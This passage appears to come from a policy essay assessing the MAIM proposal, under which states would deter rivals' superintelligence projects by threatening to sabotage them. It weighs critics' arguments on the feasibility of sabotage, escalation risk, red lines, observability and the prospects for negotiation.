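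I doubt that pooling would go so smoothly, since the chips would be spread over many sites and belong to competing companies. Pooling may also happen before any attack. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will concentrate its chips in very large clusters so that at least one Chinese developer can nearly match American developers. A country that had already pooled its chips would have fewer in reserve after a strike, so the delay would be longer than the simulation suggests. The country would also have fewer important sites, which might allow a more limited strike.

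### Is sabotage easy?

The MAIM proposal assumes that states can sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily. Hendrycks and Khoja defended this assumption in September 2025. They argued that large data centers are hard to put underground, that most AI companies have remarkably lax security, and that fixing all these weaknesses would take time and money a company needs for the race.

The critics mostly accept that an attack could do damage but doubt that it could stop a project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a country can rebuild destroyed data centers or move training elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both countries, but the paper reports no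 game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even bombing halted AI development. It acknowledges that the sample was limited.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone even if sabotage worked. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the paper's argument that a state that halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so a threatened state might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

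Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A rival that expected sabotage would have to spend resources on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods, especially handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. If it continued despite several small attacks, other states would have clearer evidence that it was seeking dominance. The simulation is compatible with this reply, since even a short delay could matter in a close race. But a government would be unlikely to risk war for a few months' delay unless it had a good plan for using the time.

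MIRI reasons that if attacks on AI projects only delay them, deterring a determined rival would require threatening targets unrelated to AI. A state that began by threatening one cluster could end up threatening power grids or ports, just as the United States went from threatening military sites in Iran to threatening power plants. The threatened state would then have much more reason to suspect unlimited aims.

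Even a modest attack might provoke severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats the risk of escalation as one of the main arguments against the view that China would attack American AI projects. He also observes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack might look more escalatory than the attacker intended.

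Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave China nearly powerless. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would cause at least a six-month delay by sabotage, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. These are rough personal estimates, but they show how three fairly likely steps can combine into an unlikely outcome.

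### What the victim did to provoke the strike

A victim can infer limited aims more easily if it knows what provoked the attack. Iraq could see that Israel objected to a reactor, but an AI project may have nothing so obvious for an attacker to object to. The critics compare its progress to slicing a salami, because each improvement is too small to justify an attack and no single step is conspicuous.

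Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully automated AI research, which MAIM is mainly meant to deter. MIRI thinks this line would leave too little time to respond, and points out that the help AI gives to researchers will grow smoothly. Schelling thought that a tacit limit had to differ in kind from its alternatives, and "no fully automated AI research" may meet that test in theory. But an outside government could hardly tell a project with few human researchers from one with none.

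MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Other governments could observe either more easily than a research method. But any specific number of chips would be arbitrary, so states would probably have to negotiate the limit rather than arrive at it by watching each other's actions. Enforcing it would also mean threatening fabs or data centers before anyone had used them for a dangerous project, and the threatened state might see this as an attempt to keep it out of advanced AI altogether.

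Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested this by taking down the American power grid. This is a fair point about preventing an attack, but it is less helpful to a government that has just lost a cluster and has to decide whether stopping the training of one model will satisfy the attacker.

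The attacker may also misjudge what the rival is doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that observing progress toward superintelligence is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. CSIS expects China to conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, which may differ from what it can do. A government could therefore attack a project that was years from success.

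An attacker that could not tell which cluster mattered would have reason to hit several, and the victim would see this as a broad attack on its industry. The same problem arises with attacks on scientists when the attacker does not know which ones are important.

### Buying time for talks

A limited strike might still be worthwhile if it gave the two governments time to negotiate. Delaney thinks China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show Washington where its limits were and leave time for a settlement. He adds that a China worried enough to attack might agree to slow its own AI development in return. That offer would be good evidence of limited aims, as would halting its own training runs. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more generally that states will accept inspections only under pressure, and that the threat of sabotage creates that pressure.

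The simulation's author doubts that an attacker could make good use of the time it gained. An attack would convince the victim that it faced a dangerous enemy. The victim would probably move its leading project into protected sites under military control, and might accept inspections and then evade them. AI safety work could also suffer, because the victim would be rushing to build systems to defend itself.

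There may also be too little time to negotiate an agreement. In the invented example, destroying 90 percent of a country's computing power delayed it by less than a year, and a strike on one cluster would usually delay it by much less. The truce talks in Korea lasted two years, and the negotiators only had to agree on a front line and the return of prisoners. An agreement on AI would need inspections. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that these would be difficult because military and civilian AI are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see military and commercial secrets. A limited strike is therefore unlikely to cause a long enough delay to negotiate a full agreement unless the governments had already worked out most of it.

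A visibly limited strike could still persuade a government to start talking. But an attacker that wanted only this would do better with a short power cut, which would leave the cluster intact so that the attacker could threaten to destroy it later. Threatening to destroy fabs would work less well, because the threat would weaken as the rival installed more chips. By the last year before superintelligence, when the attacker most needed leverage, the rival might be able to finish without the fabs.

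Other researchers prefer to reduce the reasons to strike. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter whatever military uses of AI its rivals develop. A country that could survive losing several clusters would have less reason to panic after a limited strike. But a rival still determined to stop it would know that a limited strike was useless, and would have to give up or launch a much larger attack.
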